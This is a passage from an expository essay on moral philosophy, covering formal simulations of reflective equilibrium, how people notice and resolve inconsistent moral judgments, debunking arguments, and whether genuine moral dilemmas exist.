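| s2: One should always do what makes people happiest | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| s3: It is wrong to lie to a court | accepts | accepts | no view |
| s4: It is wrong to lie to save a life | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| s5: It is wrong to cheat a widow by lying | accepts | accepts | accepts |
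| s6: A kind lie that nobody discovers is all right | no view | rejects | accepts |
| s7: The rich should give to the poor | no view | no view | accepts |

Her starting view contains a contradiction, because s2 implies that lying to save a life is not wrong. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The paper reports her final position but not her scores, which readers can calculate from the definitions.

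Her best first theory is s1 alone. It contradicts one of her commitments, s2, and it implies two things on which she had no view, s1 itself and the rejection of s6. So *D* = 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, account is 1 − (1.6/7)² ≈ 0.948, and *Z* ≈ 0.982. She then brings her commitments into line with the theory. Account rises to 1, but she has reversed one of her initial commitments, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.980:

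*Z* ≈ 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.980 = 0.998

Suppose that she had kept s2 as her only principle instead. Account and systematicity would again be 1. But she would have had to reverse s4, and she would have lost s3, on which s2 gives no verdict. Faithfulness would be 1 − (2/7)² ≈ 0.918:

*Z* ≈ 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.918 ≈ 0.992

She gives up s2 because that means losing one initial commitment, whereas keeping it would mean losing two. Each commitment counts equally, so a principle about the whole of morality has the same weight as a verdict on perjury. On the reading in the table, she ends up convinced that it is wrong to lie to save a life, which many people would say is the belief she should have dropped.

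Between these two end states, the result is the same for any weights that give faithfulness some influence, but the weights do decide whether she removes the contradiction. She could keep accepting s2 and adopt everything that s1 implies except the rejection of s2. Account would then be 0.980 and faithfulness 1, so this would score higher than giving up s2 whenever αF is greater than αA, that is, whenever she cares more about her starting point than about the fit between her theory and her commitments.

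In case C the agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent. There are now two global optima, one built on s1 and one on s2, each with *Z* ≈ 0.992, and a random choice decides which she reaches. In the run the paper describes, she adopts s2 and s3 as her principles, then drops s3 from them for simplicity. She then drops s3 as a commitment too because her theory no longer implies it, even though nothing she believed ever counted against it.

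Beisbart and colleagues prove that equilibration raises *Z*, or at least never lowers it, and they define progress as a higher *Z*. But a higher *Z* doesn't guarantee a truer view. In Case C, two agents with the same starting point can both raise *Z* as far as possible and finish with principles that contradict each other, so at least one has adopted a false principle.

### Giving up a judgment that contradicts nothing

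An agent can also lose a judgment that was in no conflict with her others. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- s1: A judge must not frame an innocent woman and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- s2: A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman instead of five.
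- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man into the trolley's path to save the five.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

The last sentence implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2. The agent begins with s1, s2 and s3, a combination that many people accept. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

If she kept all three judgments as separate principles, account and faithfulness would both be 1. Since s2 rules out s4, her theory would have three principles and a content of four sentences, so systematicity would be 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 and *Z* ≈ 0.913. If she instead adopts s4 as her only principle and reverses s2, systematicity is 1, faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² ≈ 0.938, and *Z* ≈ 0.994. She therefore concludes that the bystander must not switch the trolley. She would prefer the first option to the second, and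 so keep her original judgment, only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

The conclusion is respectable, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make such cases famous, argued for it in 2008. But the agent reaches it only because the pool contains no better principle. Suppose someone added a fifth sentence to the pool: one may kill one person to save five if and only if one does so by redirecting an existing threat. This sentence implies all three of the agent's original judgments, so she could adopt it as her only principle, keep everything she believed at the start, and score a perfect 1. Whoever chooses the pool therefore greatly influences which judgments look like mistakes.

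The trolley agent is hardly conservative, though critics often accuse reflective equilibrium of leaving people too close to where they began. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two minimal-effort procedures in 11,250 setups. One procedure reduces the starting view to a minimal set of axioms and fits the commitments to them. The other changes the starting view only if it is inconsistent, by dropping a commitment at random. With one set of weights, the model moved further from the starting view than the first procedure and removed inconsistency better than the second. With another set, it did worse on both counts. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative, but it would be safer to conclude that it need not be, because an agent who gives enough weight to her starting point will stay near it.

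### How often agents end up in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues also ran their seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points, with the weights unchanged. In 95% of these runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, they used their four original cases and varied the weights at random. Of these fixed points, 88% were global optima, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria. So the process usually finds the best state available, at least in a small example with two strong principles.

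Freivogel tested the model on 13,000 different sets of randomly generated arguments, each connecting seven sentences. Every set had two agents with different random starting points, which made 26,000 setups. He had chosen the weights because they were good at producing full equilibria, yet only 13,621 setups, about half, led to one. He then asked whether the outcome was unique:

- Of those 13,621 setups, 10,440 led to a single full equilibrium. In the other 23%, an agent could reach different equilibria from the same starting point, depending on how she broke ties.
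- In 2,444 pairs, both agents had exactly one full equilibrium to reach. Only 648 of these pairs, about 27%, reached the same one.

Freivogel thinks this result is respectable for random starting points, but he concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position on the same question. More sentences would produce more ties, and people outside a simulation have no agreed way to measure simplicity or fit.

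Agents might still move closer together without reaching the same position. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Reflection rarely drove agents apart, since 83% of the compatible pairs led to compatible results. But part of the rise has little to do with agreement, because a starting view that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other view. The share can therefore rise just because agents make their own beliefs consistent. Two positions can also be compatible because one agent has no opinion where the other has a firm one.

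Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by running the model on 30 sets of arguments, starting from every possible non-empty view (2,186 for each set). The median number of different end positions was 22, so the process ruled out most combinations of beliefs. But it did not rule out any single belief. In all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation.

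This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the starting points included every eccentric view that the sentences could express, and real people share much more than that. From a single starting point, an agent's possible equilibria covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 setups. But the result still matters for moral correction. If someone holds an appalling belief, making her views fit together may not remove it. Whether it does depends on what else she believes. Freivogel replies that people who reach drastically different equilibria should treat the difference as a reason to keep revising. That is good advice, but the agents in his simulations never learn about one another.

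He repeated the tests with other weights. In the table, similarity ranges from 0 (complete opposites) to 1 (identical positions), and the rows are ordered from the most weight on systematicity to the least.

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end | Median number of end positions |
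|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

Agents with a strong preference for simple theories come noticeably closer together, while those with a weak preference and a strong attachment to their starting points hardly converge at all. Freivogel thinks this is because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so agents who look for one often find the same one. He regards this as a strength that critics overlook. It also means that the agents agree largely because they share a preference for simple theories. Someone who thinks morality consists of many independent duties has no reason to share that preference and would give their agreement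 little weight.

The results vary with other settings too. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants over a broad range of conditions. The models' behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform. The 95% figure is therefore not a general success rate for reflective equilibrium.

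### Reflection one case at a time

In the models so far, an agent surveys the whole topic at every step. People more often meet cases one by one and adjust their principles as they go. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten agents who reflect this way. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers, and a rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For some cases, the agent has an intuition about whether to accept or reject them.

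Suppose an agent is judging which false statements are wrong. She describes each one by answering yes or no to four questions: did the speaker know it was false, did the hearer rely on it, did it harm anyone, and did the speaker gain? Her typical wrong is YYYN, a harmful lie from which the liar gained nothing, and she also counts a statement as wrong if it differs from this in only one answer. She then meets NYYY, where the speaker believed what he said and profited, but the hearer relied on it and came to harm. She feels that this is wrong too, although it differs from her typical case in two answers.

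She could suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or allow more differences. She could also change one answer in her typical case, and either NYYN or YYYY would work. Two agents with the same rule and the same intuition may choose differently, and would then disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases. One is YYNY, a profitable lie that did no harm, which only the agent who chose YYYY would call wrong.

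Such choices add up. When the ten agents started with different rules, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but the more intuitions the agents had, the further they drifted apart, because each clash between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose differently. They came close to full agreement when they also shared their habits of revision, their ranking of the features, their number of intuitions and the order in which they met the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that any real community shares this much. Their results suggest that the steps of the method are enough to prevent convergence, whereas critics usually blame different starting points.

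Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people will do no better than their simulated agents, since they designed the model to make equilibrium easy to reach. This is doubtful, because they guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium by not letting her reconsider a case after classifying it. A person who realizes years later that she classified a case wrongly can change her mind. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also warn against comparing their model directly with that of Beisbart and colleagues, because the two represent different kinds of reflection. Still, both models allow several equilibria, in one because options tie and in the other because agents settle conflicts differently.

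### Agents who take notice of one another

In a second model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents announce how they have classified each case. Brun, Betz and Beisbart explain that other agents use these announcements as precedents, especially when a rule and an intuition conflict. The abstract of *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* describes four networks, ranging from no communication between agents to communication among all of them. More connections encouraged the agents to converge on a single equilibrium but did not guarantee it.

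Courts reach consistent rulings in much the same way. But agents who follow precedents no longer judge independently, so if the first to classify a case gets it wrong, the others may copy the error.

Agreement may also depend on what people already have in common. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) used simulations to examine Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral and religious doctrines could each accept the same conception of justice through their own reflection. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart, Lohse found such agreement more likely when more of the doctrines already implied that conception, as Rawls had suspected.

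Tersman proposes that a person's judgment does not count as considered if her equals reject it. This would remove disputed judgments from the inputs to reflective equilibrium, making people less likely to finish with radically different views. The proposal comes from a wider debate about disagreement, in which conciliationists hold that a person should take it into account when someone equally competent disagrees with her, for instance by giving both opinions equal weight.

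One objection is that a person needs evidence that someone who disagrees with her is her equal, which is hard to find when they disagree about almost everything. Tersman answers that people share some moral principles and that there are ways to recognise an equal despite disagreement. Other philosophers think that a person may stand by her own view in such cases. Tersman replies that this is plausible only in situations unlike trying to justify one's moral views. He concedes that more equilibria may fit when there are fewer judgments to satisfy.

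Baumgaertner and Lassiter's first model indirectly tests the effect of setting disputed judgments aside. Its agents converged better when they had fewer intuitions, but these agents shared a starting rule, and having fewer intuitions gave them less reason to leave it. Even at their best, agents with different starting rules converged less well, on average, than agents with a shared rule did at their worst. If real people are similar, setting disputed judgments aside will help those who already share their principles and do little for those who do not.

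### What the model leaves out

Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their agents hold every commitment equally firmly. They left out strength of conviction to keep the model simple and say it would be easy to add. Adding it could change the results. For example, if the loss of s2 in case B counted for more than two ordinary commitments in the measure of faithfulness, the agent would do better with s2 as her principle than with s1.

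The model also does not represent background theories, such as a theory of what persons are, separately. Beisbart and colleagues suggest building them into the arguments, so that an argument counts as valid if it is valid given the theory. An agent could then use the theory to correct her moral views but could never correct the theory itself. The theory would be a fixed standard within the model, although reflective equilibrium was supposed to work without one.

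The simulations also can't add sentences to the pool once the process has begun. The headmaster who caned pupils for lying could learn from the results and from a former pupil's testimony. But if the sentences reporting these are missing from the pool, equilibration can't produce them. Somebody has to add them, with arguments connecting them to the headmaster's other views, and start again. The simulations therefore test how an agent deals with contradictions and loose ends among the beliefs she already has, but not what she could learn from the results of her actions or from people she had never asked.

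Her powers of reasoning, by contrast, are far beyond any person's. She sees everything that follows from each theory, and she compares every possible set of commitments before she revises her own. Freivogel mentions an attempt to justify a precautionary principle by reflective equilibrium that involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred sentences would give 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. People can examine only a handful of these, and they may hold two contradictory beliefs for years before they think of both at once.

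## How people notice inconsistent judgments and what they revise

People who have held two conflicting beliefs for years often discover the conflict only when somebody puts two cases side by side. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have studied such comparisons since 2012 and call the process moral consistency reasoning. In one of their examples, set in German-occupied Norway, a resistance fighter on the run named Jan Baalsrud collapses at a family's door, snow-blind and half dead. They nurse him, but the mother decides that they must give him up, because the Germans will kill them all if they find him. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She cannot bear the thought of that family surrendering him, and she sees no morally relevant difference between the cases, so she changes her mind about giving Jan up.

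### How consistency reasoning works

Consistency reasoning starts when someone judges two cases differently even though they look alike, and she or somebody else notices. She then looks for a morally relevant difference between the cases. If she finds one, she can keep both verdicts. Otherwise she has to revise one.

Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine shows how the search can go. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save a new suit, but acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad. A reader might reply that nobody else can save the child in the pond, while millions of people could help the starving one. Singer then adds a crowd of idle bystanders to the pond. If the reader still thinks she must wade in, the number of possible rescuers can't be the difference between the cases, and she has to look for another. Campbell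 and Kumar think two kinds of thinking alternate here. Quick, emotional reactions produce the judgments, slower reasoning proposes a difference, and another quick reaction tests whether the difference matters.

The Norwegian mother's two verdicts do not contradict each other on their own, because they concern different men. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case. The verdicts become contradictory once she adds the belief that the cases do not differ in any way that matters. The claim linking dogs to pigs produced a contradiction in the same way in the earlier example, and she has the same options for resolving hers. Logically, she could have concluded that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius.

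In reflective equilibrium, she would have looked for a principle to explain her judgments. Here she doesn't need one, because she can see that two cases are alike in what matters without being able to say what matters. Kumar and May point out in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that principles make rationalization easy, since people can read a principle strictly or loosely, or choose whichever principle suits them. Comparing cases leaves them less room to do this. Campbell allows that people who compare cases may still be guided by a principle without knowing it.

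The disadvantage is that the mother learns no general rule, so when the next fugitive arrives, she has to find or invent another case to compare with his. The philosopher Norbert Paulo would solve this with a technique from the common law, where a court that decides a case also lays down a rule for later ones. The mother might conclude that a family should shelter a person in danger, despite the risk to itself, if it has a fair chance of keeping him hidden. She could then apply this rule directly to the next fugitive.

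If the rule then gave a result she could not accept, she could narrow it, subject to two requirements that Joseph Raz formulated for courts. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the original decision, so she could not add a condition that would have allowed her to turn Jan away.

### One case against a principle

A single case can also weaken a general belief. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) asked people about the utilitarian principle that in matters of life and death one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most agreed strongly. The participants then read about a patient whose organs could save five others if someone killed him for them. Kumar and May report that participants were less confident in the principle afterwards.

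The participants could have kept the principle and decided that killing the patient was right, but on the whole they revised the principle instead. One explanation is that they had never believed it without exceptions. Lerner (2013) draws on research showing that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", even though male ducks lay none. Someone who agrees that one should always save the most lives may likewise be thinking of lifeboats and ambulances. The transplant case would then help her see what she had meant all along, without changing her mind.

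Lerner uses such findings against generalism, the view that when a principle clashes with a judgment about a case, people should by default keep the principle. The argument weakens that default but doesn't establish the opposite one, because judgments about cases have weaknesses too.

### Inconsistency in oneself and in others

Marius noticed his mother's inconsistency before she did. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is typical. They ran two online experiments with samples of 814 and 1,623 people, both representative of the UK population. In both, participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. The first experiment also found this for non-moral judgments, so the cause is probably not specific to ethics.

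In the larger experiment, the researchers tested three explanations:

- People may be reluctant to find fault with themselves. Having to account for one's judgments is supposed to reduce such motivated reasoning, so the researchers varied whether participants had to do so. It made no difference.
- People may examine others more carefully. Participants did spend longer reviewing other people's answers, but this accounted for only a fraction of the gap.
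- People may have little insight into other people's reasoning. If so, the researchers expected low confidence in the evaluations to reveal it, but their results did not support this explanation.

The last possibility matters most for moral correction. If people call others inconsistent only because they don't know the others' reasons, they are seeing errors that aren't there. Evidence from Luptakova and colleagues makes this less likely, but it relies on confidence, which is an indirect measure because a person can be confidently wrong about what someone else was thinking. The test of motivated reasoning was also indirect, so the cause of the gap is still unknown.

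Voorhoeve and his colleagues recommend that people ask others to scrutinise their moral views, according to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025). This seems better advice than trying harder to criticise oneself, because someone who overlooks an inconsistency has nothing to prompt her to look again. It works best with a critic who doesn't share the inconsistency, since a friend who also loves dogs and eats pork may see nothing wrong.

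The manner of the criticism also matters. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with signs attacking gay people. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter convinced her that the church was wrong. In Kumar and May's retelling of her account, she could appreciate the inconsistencies these friends pointed out only because they were friendly and respectful, but she might never have changed without their arguments. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so her story is weak evidence about causes. It does fit the experiments, since outsiders noticed inconsistencies she had missed.

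### Looking at the same cases again

People can remove some of their own inconsistencies when they get a second chance to answer. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale, then judged them all again. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent. In the second round, one group saw the cases one at a time, and another saw both cases of each pair on one screen. A third group also saw the pairs on one screen, but first looked at their original answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

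In the first round, participants gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. The table shows what happened to those pairs, and its last column gives the average fall in participants' inconsistency scores. Each person's score is the sum of the gaps between their answers over all five pairs, and can range from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Gap reduced (including removed) | Gap removed | No change in gap | Gap increased | Average fall in score |
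|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 56% | 38% | 37% | 7% | 23% |
| Both cases together | 68% | 52% | 25% | 7% | 38% |
| Both together, after a consistency check | 66% | 51% | 29% | 5% | 48% |

Seeing both cases together helped, though the effect was small by the usual standards (Cohen's *d* = 0.27). The researchers could not confirm that the consistency check added anything, because the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). People who admitted to an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them left it alone, and some people reduced an inconsistency they had not acknowledged.

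Part of this improvement could be due to chance. If people's answers fluctuate, pairs that were inconsistent on one occasion will often be more consistent on the next. But chance cannot easily explain why the average score for all pairs, including those that were consistent at first, fell from 5.16 to 3.16. Some participants may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted more consistent answers.

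The score measures only the gap between two answers, so it falls by the same amount whether someone gives up a prejudice or extends it to the other case. These results are therefore evidence about whether people notice errors, but provide little evidence about whether they correctly identify which answer is wrong.

### When the order of the cases decides

People often revise whichever judgment they made second. In the trolley cases, for example, people who have already condemned pushing the man off the footbridge are more likely to condemn switching the trolley. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found such order effects in professional philosophers in 2012. In 2015 they reported that philosophers' answers also changed with the wording of the question, which is called a framing effect, and that training, expertise and reflection did not remove these biases.

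Psychologists often call order effects irrational, but Kumar and May think people are probably reasoning consistently, inferring that if sacrificing one person for five is wrong on the footbridge, it is wrong at the switch too. This may well explain why the second verdict moves towards the first, but it does not justify keeping the first verdict. Two people with exactly the same views might happen to hear the cases in different orders. The one who hears about the footbridge first may end up condemning a sacrifice that the other permits, even though both have the same information.

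So an order effect can be a reasonable response to an inconsistency but an arbitrary way of resolving it. When people judge cases one after another, they have already given the first verdict by the time the conflict appears, and only the second is still undecided. The simulated agents of Baumgaertner and Lassiter had a similar difficulty, since they could not return to a case they had classified. Real people can go back, so someone who suspects that order has influenced her can imagine having met the cases in the reverse order, or consider both together before she settles on either verdict.

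Moral judgment still has some value despite these effects. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, cite a meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton in which about 80% of the intuitions exposed to framing effects did not change, and that figure excludes studies that found no effect. They add that where average answers crossed from approval to disapproval, they did so only narrowly, which suggests that people were unsure to begin with. As far as they know, changing the wording or the order has never reversed the verdict that poisoning a colleague is wrong.

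### Judgments that change by themselves

People's judgments also change when nobody has rearranged the cases or presented an argument. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could save five people by causing the death of a sixth. The judgments were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about ordinary moral opinions, based on how closely the answers matched over time, how often they shifted, and how often they reversed. Rehren had expected the judgments to be unusually unstable because the dilemmas are so hard.

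He then asked whether people had changed their answers for reasons. If a woman approves of diverting poison gas towards one worker to save five, and an argument convinces her to disapprove a week later, she would normally still disapprove a week after that. Rehren also expected people who changed for reasons to score higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures how willing people are to look for evidence against their beliefs and act on it. He concluded that reasons did not easily explain the changes.

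Neither test can rule out that people changed their judgments for a reason, since a person can find an argument convincing on Tuesday and see its flaws by Friday. Still, the result suggests that when two answers conflict, one may reflect a passing mood rather than a settled conviction. Revising a principle to fit both would then be a mistake. Before someone gives up a conviction because it conflicts with her judgment about a case, she should check that she still makes that judgment a week later.

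### Inventing a difference

Someone who wants to keep two judgments that seem inconsistent can always find some difference between the cases. Suppose Frank thinks dog fighting is cruel but sees nothing wrong with eating pork from factory farms. When a friend challenges him, he says that dogs are intelligent. She replies that pigs are just as intelligent, so he says that dogs are companions. If that fails too, he can still say that dogs and pigs are different species.

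Any difference Frank cites has to matter in other cases as well. If companionship is what makes cruelty wrong, then a breeder is allowed to make dogs fight each other as long as nobody loves them. Frank must either accept this or drop the excuse. His friend can keep constructing cases that vary only the feature he relies on, as Singer did with his bystanders, and each new excuse commits Frank to more verdicts that he may not like. If he accepted them all, consistency reasoning could not refute him, but he would have changed the view of dog fighting that he wanted to keep.

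Raz's two conditions also help by preventing a person who narrows a rule from abandoning the decision that produced it, so she can't use a new exception to excuse herself from an earlier duty. But the conditions don't determine whether the exception concerns anything that matters.

Other people also limit which excuses a person can make. Campbell and Kumar argue that someone who treats like cases differently becomes hard to predict and loses credibility, so an excuse has to satisfy his friends and neighbours as well as himself. This pressure depends on what the neighbours believe. In a town where everyone thinks that race decides what a person is owed, a slaveholder who cites race as the difference will lose nobody's trust. People who have a stake in the same excuse need someone outside the group to challenge it.

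Some differences between cases look like excuses but are morally relevant. Kumar and May consider a person who supports preferential hiring for Black applicants but not for white ones. Skin colour seems irrelevant, but a history of mistreatment, or the discrimination an applicant is likely to face, may well be relevant. The critic therefore has to describe the difference as the person sees it before dismissing it.

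### Selective debunking

People may also be wrong about why they judge two cases differently, and here experiments can help. Kumar and May use the results in what they call debunking arguments. In their sense, to debunk a belief is to show that a person's reasons for holding it are bad, which leaves open whether the belief is true. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Difference *D* is the main basis for a person's different beliefs about two similar cases. (an empirical premise)
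2. *D* is morally irrelevant. (a moral premise)
3. The person is therefore unjustified in holding one or both beliefs.

They keep the argument selective because they think attempts to debunk whole classes of moral beliefs face a dilemma. Clearly distorting influences tend to be too weak to explain many beliefs. For example, researchers thought foul smells made people judge more harshly, but a meta-analysis found only a small effect, which disappeared after correction for unpublished studies. Influences strong enough to shape much of morality, such as evolution, are not clearly distorting, because they work partly through concerns about fairness and harm that seem relevant. Comparing two similar cases is easier because experimenters can vary one feature and see whether people's judgments change.

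Kumar and May illustrate the argument with a study of judges by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges had no good reason for treating similar applicants differently. The difference could mean that hungry judges are too harsh, as people often infer, or equally that judges who have just eaten are too lenient. Kumar and May also warn against relying on one study. The empirical premise would fail if, say, weaker applications tended to come up just before meals.

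The argument thus removes an excuse for keeping both judgments, but it does not establish which one to give up. To decide, a person has to ask which judgment she has more independent reason to believe. Suppose Frank learned that he judges dogs and pigs differently only because dogs are familiar to him. He would have to treat the two alike, and if he had stronger grounds for condemning dog fighting than for accepting factory farms, he should stop accepting factory farms. The same reasoning applies to Singer's pond. In a Harvard honours thesis, Jay Musen found evidence that people treat the two children differently merely because one is nearer. Most people think distance is irrelevant, and they are surer that they must save the drowning child than that they may ignore the starving one.

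Debunking is a more direct way to choose between two judgments when the bad influence affects only one of them. Kumar and May discuss the possibility that racial bias leads people to think Black defendants are more blameworthy than they are. If research established this, those beliefs would lose their support and conflicting beliefs would gain some. Debunking one judgment needs stronger evidence than the argument about pairs, because an experiment that varies one feature can show why two verdicts differ without showing what produced either of them.

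Both versions depend on the premise that some influence is morally irrelevant, and no experiment can establish that. Kumar and May say only that the premise should be more plausible than the beliefs it is used to challenge. People can misjudge which is more plausible. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people an evolutionary argument against trusting their automatic aversion to incest, and those who read it judged sex between consenting adult siblings less harshly. Kumar and May doubt that the aversion is as unreliable as such arguments assume, because it may respond to the real risk of damaging a family. If they are right, some of those readers gave up a sound judgment for a bad reason.

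## Value conflicts that do not show a mistake

A person can also give up a sound conviction because it clashes with another sound one. Suppose Clara promises to drive her brother home from hospital and to play the organ at a friend's wedding on Saturday. The doctors expect to discharge her brother on Thursday, but his fever returns and they discharge him on Saturday, an hour before the wedding, with nobody else to fetch him. Through bad luck, Clara cannot keep both promises, but it would be odd for her to conclude that promises do not bind.

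The person with three conflicting beliefs about dogs and pigs had to be wrong about at least one of them, but Clara seems to have no false belief.

### Obligations, beliefs and desires

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the English philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of beliefs and of desires. Suppose a man believes that the last train leaves at ten and also that it leaves at eleven. Once he notices the conflict, he trusts at least one of these beliefs less, because they can't both be true. If the timetable says ten, he stops believing that the train leaves at eleven. But a woman who wants a job abroad and also wants to live near her father may want both just as much after she realizes that she can't have both. If she leaves, her desire to live near him can persist as regret.

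Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect. If Clara fetches her brother, she may be certain that she chose rightly and still feel that she has let her friend down. Williams complained that many ethical theories eliminate the obligation a person did not act on. Philosophers call what remains of that obligation moral residue, which can include regret and new duties, such as apologising or making amends.

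Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The objection has force, because people decide against such reasons all the time with nothing to regret. A shopper who buys the cheaper of two coats had a reason to buy the warmer one, but owes nobody an apology. The missing step may be that Clara's friend had a claim on her and lost something by relying on it. If so, the residue comes from what Clara owed her friend, not from the conflict between reasons alone.

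### Principles that could all have been kept

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus explained how principles can conflict without being inconsistent. A set of sentences is consistent if there is a possible world in which all of them are true. By analogy, she called a set of rules consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance.

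She illustrated this with a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If the cards are a red ace and a black two, each wins by one rule and loses by the other. But the rules are consistent, because the cards could be dealt in an order where no such pair ever comes up.

Clara's promises pass the same test. In a possible world where her brother has no fever, she drives him home on Thursday and plays the organ on Saturday. But if she had promised to sell her house to her brother alone, and had also promised to sell it to her friend alone, she could not keep both promises in any possible world. That conflict would show a mistake in what she promised, but not in her belief that promises bind.

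Marcus held that guilt over conflicts of the first kind can be appropriate even when a person could not have met every obligation, partly because it motivates people to prevent the next conflict. She thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. Clara, for example, could ask a neighbour to stand by with a car. According to 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)*, people with serious commitments often face moral conflicts. Someone who never faces one may therefore have avoided them more by making few such commitments than by planning well.

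Terrible principles can pass Marcus's consistency test. "Return runaway slaves to their owners" and "never betray a friend" pass it together, because there is a possible world in which no runaway is anybody's friend. A slaveholder's son could even follow her advice by making sure never to get to know a slave. This doesn't refute Marcus, because she did not offer consistency as proof that a set of rules is good.

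### Whether a correct morality could produce dilemmas

Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and the British philosopher W. D. Ross disagreed about a great deal, but all of them tried to show that their moral systems allow no genuine dilemmas. A genuine dilemma is a situation in which a person does wrong whatever she does. There is a short argument against the possibility. Let *A* be fetching the brother, *B* playing at the wedding, and O(*A*) the claim that Clara ought, all things considered, to do *A*:

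1. O(*A*)
2. O(*B*)
3. Clara cannot do both *A* and *B*.
4. If O(*A*) and O(*B*), then O(*A* and *B*).
5. If O(*A* and *B*), then Clara can do both *A* and *B*.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that she ought to do both. The fifth then implies that she can do both, which contradicts the third. Anyone who accepts the third claim therefore has to give up one of the others.

Williams rejected the fourth claim. He thought that Clara ought to do each of the two things, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to do both, just as a diner may want each of two puddings without wanting both. His opponents reject the first or the second. Ross, for example, held that a promise creates a duty that binds unless another duty outweighs it. If her brother's need is greater, Clara ought, all things considered, to fetch him, and she does nothing wrong by missing the wedding.

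Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist also have to explain the regret people feel after such choices. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, considers the objection that a theory is inadequate if it has no room for genuine dilemmas. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes dilemmas from situations that merely resemble them, which is one way to answer this objection. A choice can be agonising without being a dilemma, and someone who does the right thing may still owe an apology. Someone who cannot help everyone in equal need does not necessarily wrong those she leaves out, if none of them has a particular claim on her.

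An example from Williams's own later work supports this side. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel far worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't. But he has broken no obligation, so feeling anguish does not prove that a person has done wrong.

The strongest cases for Williams are those in which neither duty outweighs the other. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children to save. An opponent can say that she ought to save one or the other and does no wrong whichever she saves. This seems right as a judgment about blame, but it is less convincing as an account of what she owed the child she did not choose.

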